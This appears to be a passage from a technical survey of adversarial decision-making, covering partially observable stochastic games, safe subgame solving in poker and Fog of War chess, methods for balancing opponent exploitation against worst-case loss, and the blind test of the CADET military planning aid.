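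The gap closes when both players can randomise. An attacker that chooses at random whether to deceive can make any belief between 0.2 and 0.8 correct, including 5/7, and both sides of the equation then equal 20/7. That is the value of the original game without a scout, so a scout this easy to fool doesn't help the defender. McEneaney and Singh acknowledge that the assumption is hard to check in a given problem, but argue that a theory without it would give no usable result. This is a reasonable argument for using the method to design controllers, but a defender can't rely on the guarantee without checking the assumption.

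### How the computation grows

The list of possible beliefs can grow exponentially. McEneaney and Singh put the worst case at (#W)ᵗ after t steps, where #W is the number of actions open to the opponent. With four actions, that is about a million after ten steps. The growth may be even faster, because the opponent can choose a different action for each true state. In the scout's example, two actions and two states give four rules per report, or about a million sequences of rules after ten reports. Many of these sequences lead to the same belief, though, so only 21 different beliefs remain. Merging or discarding entries can therefore greatly reduce the computation in some games.

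Planning backwards through McEneaney's later deception games is harder. He represents the value of the game as the minimum of Z simple functions. With U actions for the defender and W for the opponent, each step back replaces Z with U × Z^W. If U, W and the initial Z are all 2, the number of functions grows from 2 to over two billion in four steps. McEneaney shows that the best way to approximate such a set with fewer functions is to keep some of the existing ones, so the program only has to decide which to drop.

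McEneaney and Singh suggest that the cautious controller may be the practical choice for larger problems. It isn't clear which method would do better with a fixed amount of computing time.

### Games in which the opponent sees everything

The one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees everything and the other gets only partial signals, is now a standard model. In *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017) describe the defender's best policy as robust against an opponent with perfect information. It therefore also protects against an opponent who knows less. The earlier example of the intruder who wanted one of two documents is a game of this kind in which the state never changes.

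Restated in losses, the value of the game satisfies

V(b) = min over μ₁, max over μ₂, of the expected value of [ loss at this step + δV(b′) ].

Here b is the defender's probability distribution over states, and μ₁ gives the probabilities of the defender's actions. The opponent sees the state, so its rule μ₂ gives action probabilities for each state. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from b, the defender's action, the observation and μ₂. The equation is the robust Bellman equation with beliefs in place of states.

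A single distribution is enough to define the value because solving the equation gives the opponent's rule along with the defender's. McEneaney's function instead accounts for all the rules the opponent might have used. A single distribution makes the problem smaller, but b′ is the correct belief only if the opponent follows the rule used to calculate it.

Even so, there are infinitely many beliefs, and solving these games is at least as hard as planning under partial observation without an opponent. That problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The main method, heuristic search value iteration, keeps a lower and an upper bound on V and tightens them by solving a sequence of one-step games. Horák and colleagues proved that it converges.

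In *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, Hammar and Alpcan (2026) write that this method is the only one with demonstrated reliability but is limited to small games. Their alternative replaces the continuous range of beliefs with a finite set of representative ones, solves the game on that set and extends the solution to the other beliefs. If V varies by at most ε among the beliefs that share a representative, the error is at most ε/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.99, as in their tests, the bound is 100ε.

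They tested both methods on games of network defence, pursuit and patrolling. The largest pursuit game had a grid of only 12 cells. The new method took 33 seconds on average to reduce the error to 10, compared with 162 seconds for the older one. An error of 10 is fairly coarse, since the total discounted reward in the pursuit and patrolling games can't exceed 100. Given enough time, the older method reached slightly smaller errors.

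Hammar and Alpcan also applied their method to a network with 500 components and 10,000 possible observations, which is far too large for the older method. To make this feasible, they used only 100 representative beliefs, all of which assume that the attacker has compromised at most one component. That suits a game in which the defender mostly has to decide whether an attack has begun, but it would be a poor choice if the attacker could spread quietly. The resulting policies were less exploitable than those of a learning algorithm given the same time, although this could only be estimated, by training programs to play against the policies.

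If both sides have hidden information, each must also consider what the other believes. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* (Horák and Bošanský, 2019) studies the easier case in which each player can work out the other's beliefs, and closely approximates the value of games with hundreds of states. For the general zero-sum case, *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) gives the first method based on heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) that provably comes within any chosen error of an optimal solution in finite time.

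### Why one part of a game can't be solved alone

In chess, where both players see the board, a program can replan by solving the rest of the game from its current belief and ignoring everything else. This fails when information is hidden, and *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain why.

Only the opponent sees how a fair coin lands. It can sell the coin, which gains it 0.50 on heads and loses it 0.50 on tails, or it can play on, and the defender then guesses how the coin landed. If the opponent plays on, it gains 1 when the guess is wrong and loses 1 when it is right. The defender should guess heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 3/4. Playing on then gives the opponent the same expected gain as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and its average gain is zero. If the selling values for heads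 and tails were swapped, the defender's two probabilities would swap too. The defender's best strategy after the opponent plays on therefore depends on what the opponent would have gained or lost by selling.

A defender with the correct belief can still play an exploitable strategy. When both sides play optimally, the opponent plays on equally often with heads and with tails, so the defender should consider them equally likely. Every way of guessing then has an expected loss of zero in the rest of the game, and a program that solves only that part with this belief may well settle on always guessing heads. An opponent who knows this will sell on heads and play on with tails, for an average gain of 0.75. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls this approach unsafe re-solving and reports that in practice it leads to highly exploitable policies.

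Brown and Sandholm start instead from a rough policy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improve it one part at a time. A method is safe if the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. One way to ensure this is to solve each part as if the opponent could decline to enter it and take what it could have earned there against the blueprint. The defender then can't improve its result against one kind of coin by letting the opponent earn more with the other.

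In the example, the blueprint's opponent plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails, so the defender puts the chance of heads at 60% when the opponent plays on. The blueprint also makes the defender forfeit a quarter of the time, although forfeiting is never sensible.

| Defender's policy after the opponent plays on | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Opponent's best average gain |
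|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Solving this part alone, from the belief | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Safe method that improves the result equally for both coins | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Taking into account what the opponent gave up by not selling | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The last method works because an opponent who plays on with heads has given up a sure 0.50, so the defender can let the opponent win more often there. A program that uses this method on several parts of the game has to divide the allowance between them, because if two later branches each used all of it, the opponent could gain more overall than the calculation allowed. Brown and Sandholm used these methods in *Libratus*, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

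### Search in Fog of War chess

Programs solve part of a poker game safely by considering every situation consistent with the players' shared knowledge. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) distinguishes this approach from knowledge-limited solving, which considers only some of those situations. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million combinations of hidden cards, which fit easily in a computer's memory.

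The numbers are much larger in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that a player often can't tell a million positions apart, and sometimes a billion. Shared knowledge can leave as many as 10¹⁸ positions open, because they include positions that one player knows to be false but that their opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. Two positions that look unrelated may be connected by nine steps of such reasoning.

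Their program, *Obscuro*, drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows that *Obscuro* has ruled that position out. It keeps a full list of the positions that fit its observations, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them for each move. It builds a game tree from these, then repeatedly computes an approximate equilibrium and uses it to choose where to extend the tree. Dropping positions can make the result unsound, because a dropped position may still affect the best move, as the unsold coin did. Zhang and Sandholm accept this theoretical risk but argue that it is often harmless in practice.

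Running on ordinary consumer hardware, *Obscuro* scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program, won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength and beat the top-ranked human player 16–4. Two evenly matched players would produce a score at least that lopsided in only about one in 85 matches. These results don't measure how much a player who knew the program's policy could win. The top-ranked player had one night to study the first ten games, while a determined opponent might have months.

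*Obscuro* chooses among at most three moves, and randomises only when doing so appears safe from its calculations. Surprisingly, given the case for randomising, it scored 70.2% in a test against a version of itself that randomised more freely. Calculated probabilities are approximate, so a program that follows them exactly will sometimes play a move that looked good only because the search was shallow.

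| Game | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One side sees everything, older method | About a dozen states in Hammar and Alpcan's tests | Value with a small error |
| One side sees everything, representative beliefs | 501 states, 10,000 observations | Approximate policy, estimated exploitability |
| Both sides can reconstruct each other's beliefs | Hundreds of states | Close approximation of the value |
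| Two-player no-limit hold'em | 10¹⁶¹ decision points | Beat top professionals, with safe re-solving |
| Fog of War chess | Up to a billion positions a player can't tell apart | Beat the top-ranked human, without a guarantee |

The card and board games are far larger than the security games, but they have features that help the programs. They always end, whereas the standard poker algorithms can't be used on the security games in Hammar and Alpcan's tests because those games have no fixed length. *Obscuro* also uses Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, to evaluate positions. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the full program scored 81.9% against the weakened one. The weakened version still beat the previous best program, scoring 55%, so better search made up for some of the loss. A defender in a real conflict would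 usually have to build even a simple evaluation like this from scratch.

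## Between trusting a prediction and assuming the worst

A guard who predicts the next attack from past ones and goes there can lose 5.7 a night to an attacker who makes the same calculation. The guard can stick to the equilibrium mixture instead, but then gains nothing from an attacker's bad habits. Several methods let the defender choose something in between by setting a number that ranges from full trust in a prediction to full protection against the worst case.

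### What it costs to use a prediction

Suppose the defender's opponent model predicts an attack on B with certainty. If the defender guards A with probability p, the predicted loss is 4p. When p is below its equilibrium value of 5/7, the worst case is an attack on A, so lowering p by 0.1 raises the worst-case loss by 1 and lowers the predicted loss by 0.4.

| Extra worst-case loss accepted | Probability of guarding A | Predicted loss | Worst-case loss |
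|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.614 | 2.46 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 2.06 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 1.26 | 6.86 |
| 7.14 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

This is a bet at fixed odds, and the dial changes only the size of the stake. Each unit staked wins 0.4 if the attack comes at B and loses 1 if it comes at A, so over a single night the expected gain is positive only if the chance of an attack at B is above 5/7.

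### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, imagine a player who has studied an old version of an opponent's program and expects the new version to play three hands in four the same way. They represent this belief as a game in which the opponent must follow the player's model of the old version with probability c and can otherwise play as it likes. The player can't tell which case it is facing. Its equilibrium policy in this game, called a restricted Nash response, is an ordinary equilibrium policy when c = 0 and a best response to the model when c = 1.

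The free opponent knows that the player is trying to exploit the model, which changes the player's best strategy. Suppose the defender in the guard example trusts the prediction of B with c = 0.1 and assumes that the attacker otherwise plays the usual equilibrium mixture. The chance of an attack on B is then 0.74, slightly above 5/7, so the best response is to guard B every night. A free attacker would see this and strike A. In the modified game the defender has to allow for that and so keeps p at 5/7 for every c below 5/7.

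When c rises above 5/7, the restricted Nash response jumps to guarding B every night. At exactly 5/7, any p from 0 to 5/7 is optimal. Adjusting c therefore doesn't single out the intermediate probability of 0.614, and a defender who wants it has to find it another way. The response changes more gradually in larger games, which have many decisions, because the player can use the model in some situations and ignore it in others.

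Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model as any policy whose worst-case loss is no larger. The free opponent always plays the most damaging reply to the response, so a rival policy with no larger worst-case loss would lose no more to that opponent. If the rival also did better against the model, it would do better in the modified game overall, which is impossible because the response is already the best policy there. McCracken and Bowling had earlier proposed searching directly for the best policy within a given worst-case loss, but the computation was too heavy for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Computing a restricted Nash response only requires solving one modified game, which took less than a day for poker.

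Johanson and colleagues tested it in two-player limit Texas hold'em against programs built by several methods. They measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who always folds loses 750. For each of seven opponents, they built a best response to a model based on about five million observed hands, and a restricted response with a worst-case loss of about 100. The table compares the policies aimed at A60, a weak program, with an approximate equilibrium policy.

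| Policy | Against A60 | Average over eight opponents | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to the model of A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The restricted response wins much less against A60 but avoids nearly all of the danger. It also does better when the model is slightly wrong. Two of the opponents, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. A best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. The corresponding restricted responses won 105 and 111.

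Four of the seven restricted responses had a better average than the equilibrium policy and three had a worse one, so a response made for the wrong opponent offers little advantage. Choosing among several of them during play worked better. A program that picked from four restricted responses according to its results beat two unfamiliar competition programs by more than the equilibrium policy did. A program that picked from four best responses did badly against them. The worst-case figure of 100 applies only to the simplified poker game that the team solved, which has about 6 billion states, compared with 9 × 10¹⁷ in the full game.

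### Capping the loss

The defender can also cap the worst-case loss directly, then choose the plan that does best against the model within that cap. In the guard example, a cap of 1 gives p = 0.614, as the first table shows. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies this kind of cap to every plan, including those meant only to gather data. With a cap of 1, a defender who wants to see how the attacker reacts can try any p between 0.61 and 0.96.

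Even with a cap of zero, a player can use a prediction in repeated games, where Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that it is possible to exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. Researchers had once conjectured that this was impossible, as *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) recounts. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) summarise the rule as keeping track of what the opponent's mistakes have been worth and risking at most that amount.

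For example, suppose there is a third site, C, where an attack causes the defender a loss of 1. At equilibrium the guard never goes to C and the attacker never strikes it. If the attacker strikes C anyway, the defender's loss is 20/7 − 1, or about 1.86, below the equilibrium value. The next night, the defender can risk this amount on the prediction that the attacker will strike B, and guard A with probability 0.53. If the attack comes at B, the expected loss is 2.11 instead of 2.86. If it comes at A, the expected loss is 4.71, and the total for the two nights is 5.71, the same as for two nights of equilibrium play.

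The tally must count only the attacker's mistakes, not the defender's luck. Suppose the defender in the original two-site game loses nothing on the first night because the guard happened to be at the right site, and then risks the "profit" of 20/7 on the second night. An attacker who strikes A both times then causes an expected loss of 7.76 over the two nights instead of 5.71. The correct rule never lets the defender risk anything in that game, because either attack causes an expected loss of 20/7 against the equilibrium guard, so neither is a mistake.

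*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) gets a similar result by combining minimax play with regret minimisation, which means learning to do nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. This method provably exploits weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games with almost no expected risk. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses a simpler method, an adjustable weight between a policy that relies on the player's beliefs about the opponent's type and a safe policy.

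### Paying a fictitious adversary's way

Restricted responses and caps both start from a supplied model, whereas a strategically robust equilibrium uses the other players' own equilibrium policies as the prediction. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) defines this equilibrium for single-round games. Each player chooses its best action against the worst case in a set of behaviours similar to the others' equilibrium behaviour. Similarity is measured by optimal transport, which depends on how much probability must move between actions and how far. Unlike relative entropy, this measure lets the adversary use actions that have zero probability in the prediction. Such an equilibrium exists whenever an ordinary mixed equilibrium does, and in games with finitely many actions it is no harder to compute.

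In their example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter at the kerb. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. One Nash equilibrium is for the car to keep its speed and the family to wait, but if the family crosses anyway, the car loses 50 and the family loses 100. If both sides plan for the worst, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. The sensible outcome, in which the car slows down and the family waits, is a strategically robust equilibrium at a suitable setting of the dial, though it is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a pair of worst-case choices.

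In a zero-sum game like the guard's, changing this parameter has no effect, because the equilibrium policy is already the worst-case policy. It matters when the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. Suppose the thief still gains 1 from an unguarded A and 4 from an unguarded B, but both sides now choose simultaneously. The defender plans against a fictitious adversary who can strike A with a different probability than the thief would, but who incurs a penalty of m times the square of the difference. The actual thief maximises its own gain.

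| Penalty m | Defender guards A | Thief strikes A | Defender's expected loss | Loss if the attack is on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (Nash) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 2.86 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.56 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.90 | 7.76 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0 | 2.04 | 4.90 |
| near 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

A little caution makes the defender better off even though the thief is exactly as predicted. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender is willing to leave A mostly unguarded only if attacks there are rare enough. A cautious defender overestimates how often they will come, so the actual attacks must be rarer still. The thief is willing to attack A less often because he is indifferent between the sites when p = 1/5. This gain is unreliable at m = 20, because an indifferent thief has no reason to attack A with probability 0.11 rather than 0.29. It is reliable at m = 12, where the thief strictly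 prefers B. At smaller values of m, caution starts to lower the defender's payoff but also to protect against an attack on A.

### Strategic robustness over many steps

Velasevic and colleagues extend the idea to games in which a state develops over time. Write v for the opponent's predicted action, d for the action that the fictitious adversary takes in its place, and u for the decision maker's own action. The decision maker minimises the largest value, over all policies for d, of

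the sum over the steps of [ loss − s‖d‖² − m‖d − v‖² ],

plus a loss for the final state. The number m is the penalty for departing from the prediction, and s is a penalty on the adversary's action itself. With s = 0 and m growing without limit, the adversary has to do what the opponent would do, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. If m shrinks to zero while s stays above a minimum level, the prediction drops out and the problem becomes H-infinity control, with s in the role of γ². The direct penalty s is necessary at that end, because without it the adversary could push without limit.

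Between these limits, the two penalties combine into a single penalty of weight s + m on the adversary's departure from m/(s + m) times the predicted action. When s = m, the departure is measured from half the predicted action. In the one-step problem from the section on robust control, suppose the opponent is predicted to help with a push of −1/2. A decision maker who trusts the prediction plays −1/4. The best action is −1/3 with m = 2 and s = 0, −3/7 with both penalties at 2, and −2/3 with s = 2 and no prediction, as before.

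The motivating example has two players and a single number as the state, which grows by 5% a step if neither player acts. Each player is penalized for its own effort and for the state's final distance from zero, so each would like the other to do the work. At the Nash equilibrium, the state is multiplied by about 0.98 per step for most of the game. If player 1 protects itself against player 2 with m = 1.2, the factor is about 0.464. Shrinking faster has no value in itself, because the state is penalized only at the end, but it leaves room for error. If player 2's feedback is 0.03 weaker than expected, the state grows in the Nash case, while the robust case remains stable by a wide margin.

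Caution also helps with the problem shown by Başar's counterexample, that a game can have too many equilibria. Over a limited number of steps, games of this type have a unique robust equilibrium, provided that players react optimally after every deviation and certain matrices meet conditions a program can check as it runs. Over an unlimited future, little is known about ordinary equilibria outside zero-sum games. Velasevic and colleagues prove that if the players are cautious enough, there is exactly one equilibrium within a large region, and that players who take turns computing best responses will reach it. Their earlier paper, *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), covers games with a limited number of steps. In both papers, a player can set m separately for each opponent and so trust some more than others.

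### The experiments

In one experiment, two players steer a number from 1 to 0 in three steps. Player 2's action has a constant random error with a standard deviation of 2, and the table gives player 1's cost over 100,000 runs.

| Percentile of player 1's cost | Trusts player 2 | Robust (m = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 25th | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| 50th | 5.18 | 4.40 |
| 75th | 15.09 | 11.67 |
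| 95th | 43.74 | 33.03 |

The robust policy does worse when little goes wrong and about a quarter better in the bad cases. An error of 2 at every step is very large when the task is only to move by 1, so this test favors a cautious policy.

A second experiment uses a star-shaped network, with one node in the centre and four around it. Each node's objective is to end near 5 with little effort. The centre's cost is 2.45 if it trusts the others and 4.51 if it uses the robust policy. When two of the outer nodes turn hostile, its cost is 19.70 if it trusts them and 9.18 if it uses the robust policy. The robust policy therefore has the lower average cost if the nodes turn hostile in more than about one run in six. The team designed the robust controller against a fictitious adversary, and the hostile nodes followed that adversary's policy, so an opponent that planned its own attack on the controller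 might do more damage.

The team also found cases in which robustness did no harm or improved results, which they call a free lunch. When the two players steering a number both became cautious, each worked harder in case the other did too little, and their combined cost fell over part of the range. In a game where four firms invest to win shares of a market worth 30, each firm's return rose from 3.69 to 5.46 as m fell from 0.4 to 0.05. In another market game, where the price falls as supply rises, the return rose from 46.3 at m = 5 to 53.0 at m = 2, then dropped to 48.5 at m = 1. Fearing that its rivals would flood the market, each firm produced less, which kept prices up.

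These gains depend on all the firms being cautious. A single firm that dropped its caution could earn more at the others' expense, since a cautious output is not the best response to what the rivals actually do. Such gains are impossible against an enemy whose gain is exactly our loss, because no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than the value of the game. The thief's case lies between these two, and the defender gained there because the thief preferred B.

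*Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* limits the adversary with a budget instead of a penalty. Each aircraft plans its route while a fictitious adversary alters the other aircraft's controls to bring them as close to it as possible. The squares of these alterations can add up to at most ε². If each control moves an aircraft directly, the adversary can displace it by up to ε√H after H steps, so the region to avoid widens with time. The adversary picks a separate path for every time step, because a collision at any one moment would be catastrophic.

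With up to eight aircraft, the method chose safer routes where the risk of collision was high and left the other routes almost unchanged, with a modest increase in computing time. It stays fast because the planners can replace the whole game with a single optimisation problem. That works only if all the aircraft have the same budget ε and all want to keep their distance. The method is built for neighbours who make mistakes, and it does not carry over directly to an enemy such as an interceptor, which wants to get closer to the drone it is chasing.

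### Mistakes beyond the horizon

Most programs that search only a few moves ahead assume perfect play beyond that point, which can prevent them from using an opponent model well. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) gives an example. The opponent secretly sets a coin to heads or tails, and the player wins 1 by guessing correctly. If the player correctly guesses tails, the opponent may choose to give the player 10 instead of 1, which no rational opponent would do.

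Suppose the model correctly predicts that this opponent picks heads two-thirds of the time and always hands over the 10. The best response is to guess tails every time, for an average of 10/3. The equilibrium policy, which is to guess at random, earns 2. A program that uses the model but stops searching just before the opponent's last choice assumes that the opponent will hand over 1. It therefore guesses heads every time and earns 2/3, less than a player who guesses at random without a model.

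Milec and colleagues' method applies the opponent model beyond the search's depth limit. At that limit, each player picks one complete policy for the rest of the game from a short list, and the program uses the expected result for that pair of policies. To represent an opponent who follows the model, the program replaces the opponent's list with the model. The rest of the search is a restricted Nash response, which keeps some protection in case the opponent is rational. In poker and the board game Battleship, the method more than doubled the gain against opponents who make mistakes beyond the depth limit.

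### Checking the policy before playing it

The protection in a restricted response depends on how the program built it, and a poor model can lead to a larger loss than the user intended. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check the finished policy instead. Their program works in four steps:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations and marks an action only when its frequency differs from the equilibrium frequency by a clear margin. The statistical test stays valid however often the program looks at the data.
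2. It builds a cautious model that contains the smallest deviations consistent with the counts.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of c.
4. For each response, it computes how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and it plays the response only if that amount is within a budget set by the user.

The check in step 4 does not use the model. If the model is wrong, the program may gain nothing, but its expected loss per hand stays within the budget.

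They tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, against 24 flawed opponents for 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain per hand | Largest worst-case loss of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model, played half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with c fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
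| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The program earned 6.2 times as much as a rival that waited for proof of a profit before switching to a best response. It had only a small advantage over a policy with c fixed at 0.5, which also happened to stay within the budget. In a separate comparison, a fixed c of 0.7 exceeded 0.15 by 65%, and the method would have given the user no warning beforehand. The certificate mainly lets the user know the limit in advance.

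The program captured only about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge could have won. Most of the shortfall comes from lack of data, since confirming a change in frequency from 0.10 to 0.28 takes on the order of a thousand observations, and 800 hands supply only tens for each group of situations. Among the twelve opponents whose flaws were spread thinly over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. The check takes milliseconds, but it requires searching the whole game, which is infeasible for Fog of War chess.

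### Who sets the dial

The numbers on these dials mean different things, and some are much easier to choose than others.

| Dial | What the defender has to know | Guard's probability at A if the model predicts B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust c in a restricted response | The chance that the opponent follows the model | 5/7 if c is below 5/7, 0 if it is above |
| Cap ε on the extra worst-case loss | How much it can afford to lose | 5/7 − ε/10 |
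| Penalty m on departures from the prediction | How much damage justifies a given departure | 5/7 − 2m/49 |

A commander can answer the question about the cap without knowing anything about the opponent. The chance that an enemy will follow a model is a guess, and I know of no experiment that would measure it for an enemy met once. Johanson and colleagues also used a cap in effect, adjusting c until the worst-case loss was about 100. The penalty m has no natural unit. The best m was 2 in one market game and the smallest value tested in the other, and the team could find these settings only by trying several values in a simulation where it knew all the payoffs.

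If the opponent is consistent, data can partly determine how far to trust a prediction. Like Bianchin and colleagues' controller, *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a shrinking set of possible opponents, and the set contains the true one with high probability. In the guard example, a program that starts each count at 1 estimates the chance of an attack on B at above 5/7 after two attacks there. A defender who wants 95% confidence that the chance is above 5/7 needs nine attacks on B in a row, which an attacker playing the equilibrium mixture would produce about 5% of the time.

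### An opponent who wants to be trusted

All of this evidence comes from the opponent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that an opponent may play one way at first and then take advantage of the player's response, as the saboteur did when it posed as a thief on the first night. An attacker gives up nothing by deceiving a guard who follows the equilibrium mixture, so it can strike B nine nights in a row. If the defender then moves the guard to B for good and the tenth attack is on A, the defender loses 10 instead of 2.86. With a cap of 1, the defender loses 3.86.

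The cap limits how much a deceiver can take, but deception remains profitable. Whether a defender should use the prediction depends on how long a real habit would last. With a cap of 1, the defender gains 0.4 a night from a genuine habit and loses 1 once to a deceiver, then recognizes the deception and returns to the mixture. If the habit would last ten more nights, the prediction is worth using when the chance that the habit is genuine is above 1/5. For a single night, the chance has to be above 5/7.

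Li and Huang tested such a deceiver, which showed a large weakness until the program began to exploit the weakness, and then played the best reply to the program's policy. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25. In 36,000 hands across three games, against this opponent and two other adaptive ones, the expected loss never exceeded the certified amount by more than the solver's error.

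Even with a cap on each round, the allowed losses add up. A budget of 0.15 chips per hand allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, far more than the deceiver in the test took, and an opponent who knows the program's policy on every hand could in principle collect all of it. Ganzfried and Sandholm's tally avoids this by limiting the total loss, but the program must wait for the opponent to make a mistake before trying to exploit them. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue for a looser standard than strict safety. In a large game, even a policy that doesn't try to exploit anyone is somewhat exploitable, because no computer can solve the game exactly.

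A deceptive attacker can also choose when to exploit the defender. Suppose all losses are twenty times as large on the last night of a campaign because both sites are full. An attacker who has struck B every night so far gives up 0.4 a night to a defender with a cap of 1, or 3.6 over nine nights. If the defender keeps p at 0.614 on the last night, it loses 20 more to an attack on A than it would with the mixture. If it keeps the cap at 1 in absolute terms, p must rise back to 0.709 that night, and the attacker gains almost nothing by waiting. A fixed penalty m has the same effect, because larger losses increase the fictitious adversary's gain from departures while the penalty stays the same. A trust level doesn't protect the defender in this way, because multiplying every loss by twenty leaves the restricted Nash response unchanged. A defender who trusts the model with c above 5/7 will therefore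 guard B on the last night too.

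## Tests of combined systems: CADET and RAID

Most of the programs in the previous sections played cards or board games, or ran in small simulations. Two US military research systems, CADET and RAID, applied planning and adversarial reasoning to whole battles, and experienced officers judged or used them. Both systems are now of historical interest, and how their builders tested them matters more today than how well they performed.

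### How CADET builds a plan

A brigade commander usually gives the staff a sketch and a short statement of the operation. The staff works out who moves when, by which route and with how much fuel, and how the enemy may respond. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, automated much of this work. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) report in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* that it turned between 2 and 20 high-level tasks into as many as 500 scheduled actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

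CADET uses hierarchical task planning. Its rules break each task into smaller ones, whereas a classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. An order to lay a minefield, for example, expands into a move if the unit is out of range and a resupply if it has too few mines. The program expands 10 to 20 activities at a time, then assigns them to units, finds routes and estimates losses before expanding more, so later details can take account of earlier ones. It almost never backtracks. If a unit can't arrive in time, the program finishes the plan anyway and highlights the problem, because officers often know a way round it.

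CADET uses the same kind of rules to add enemy actions to the plan. When one unit passes through the lines of another, both are exposed to artillery. A rule attached to that activity checks for enemy guns within range and, if it finds any, adds enemy fire as a reaction. A rule attached to the enemy fire then adds two counteractions, locating the guns and shooting back. The chain always stops there. Kott and colleagues found that longer chains added detail without helping the user, since nobody could be confident that the enemy's reaction would happen.

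The program never compares alternative moves and their consequences, as minimax search does. Kott and colleagues considered game-theoretic methods but decided against them, because a game solver would have produced its own strategy when the commander had already chosen one, and because much of a brigade's work, such as coordination between units, doesn't resemble moves on a board. They accept that a rule may predict a reaction that a sensible enemy would avoid, which can make a large part of the plan wrong. An enemy could also exploit the rules. If it knew the one about artillery, it could open fire with a few guns it was willing to lose, wait for the reply, and then shell the crossing from somewhere else.

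Kott and Ownby concede in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* that the foresight in CADET's plans is "largely an illusion". The plans looked far-sighted because CADET works backwards from the key events in the commander's sketch and schedules preparations well ahead of them.

### The blind test

Kott and colleagues tested CADET on five brigade attacks from past exercises, for which officers had already written plans by hand. A retired officer edited 2–3% of the entries in CADET's plans. Judges might have been prejudiced for or against computers, so the team prepared each plan in two styles, one tidy and machine-like, the other with misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations typical of a human. Nine judges, nearly all serving officers, each graded four plans on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical of current practice. They didn't know who had produced the plans, and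 no judge saw the same operation twice.

CADET's plans scored 4.2 on average and the human staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. A CADET plan took 0.4 person-hours, against about 16 for a manual one, an estimate based on similar exercises. The 0.4 leaves out the time needed to enter the sketch, which the team expected to receive in digital form, but entering it would have to take many hours to cancel the advantage.

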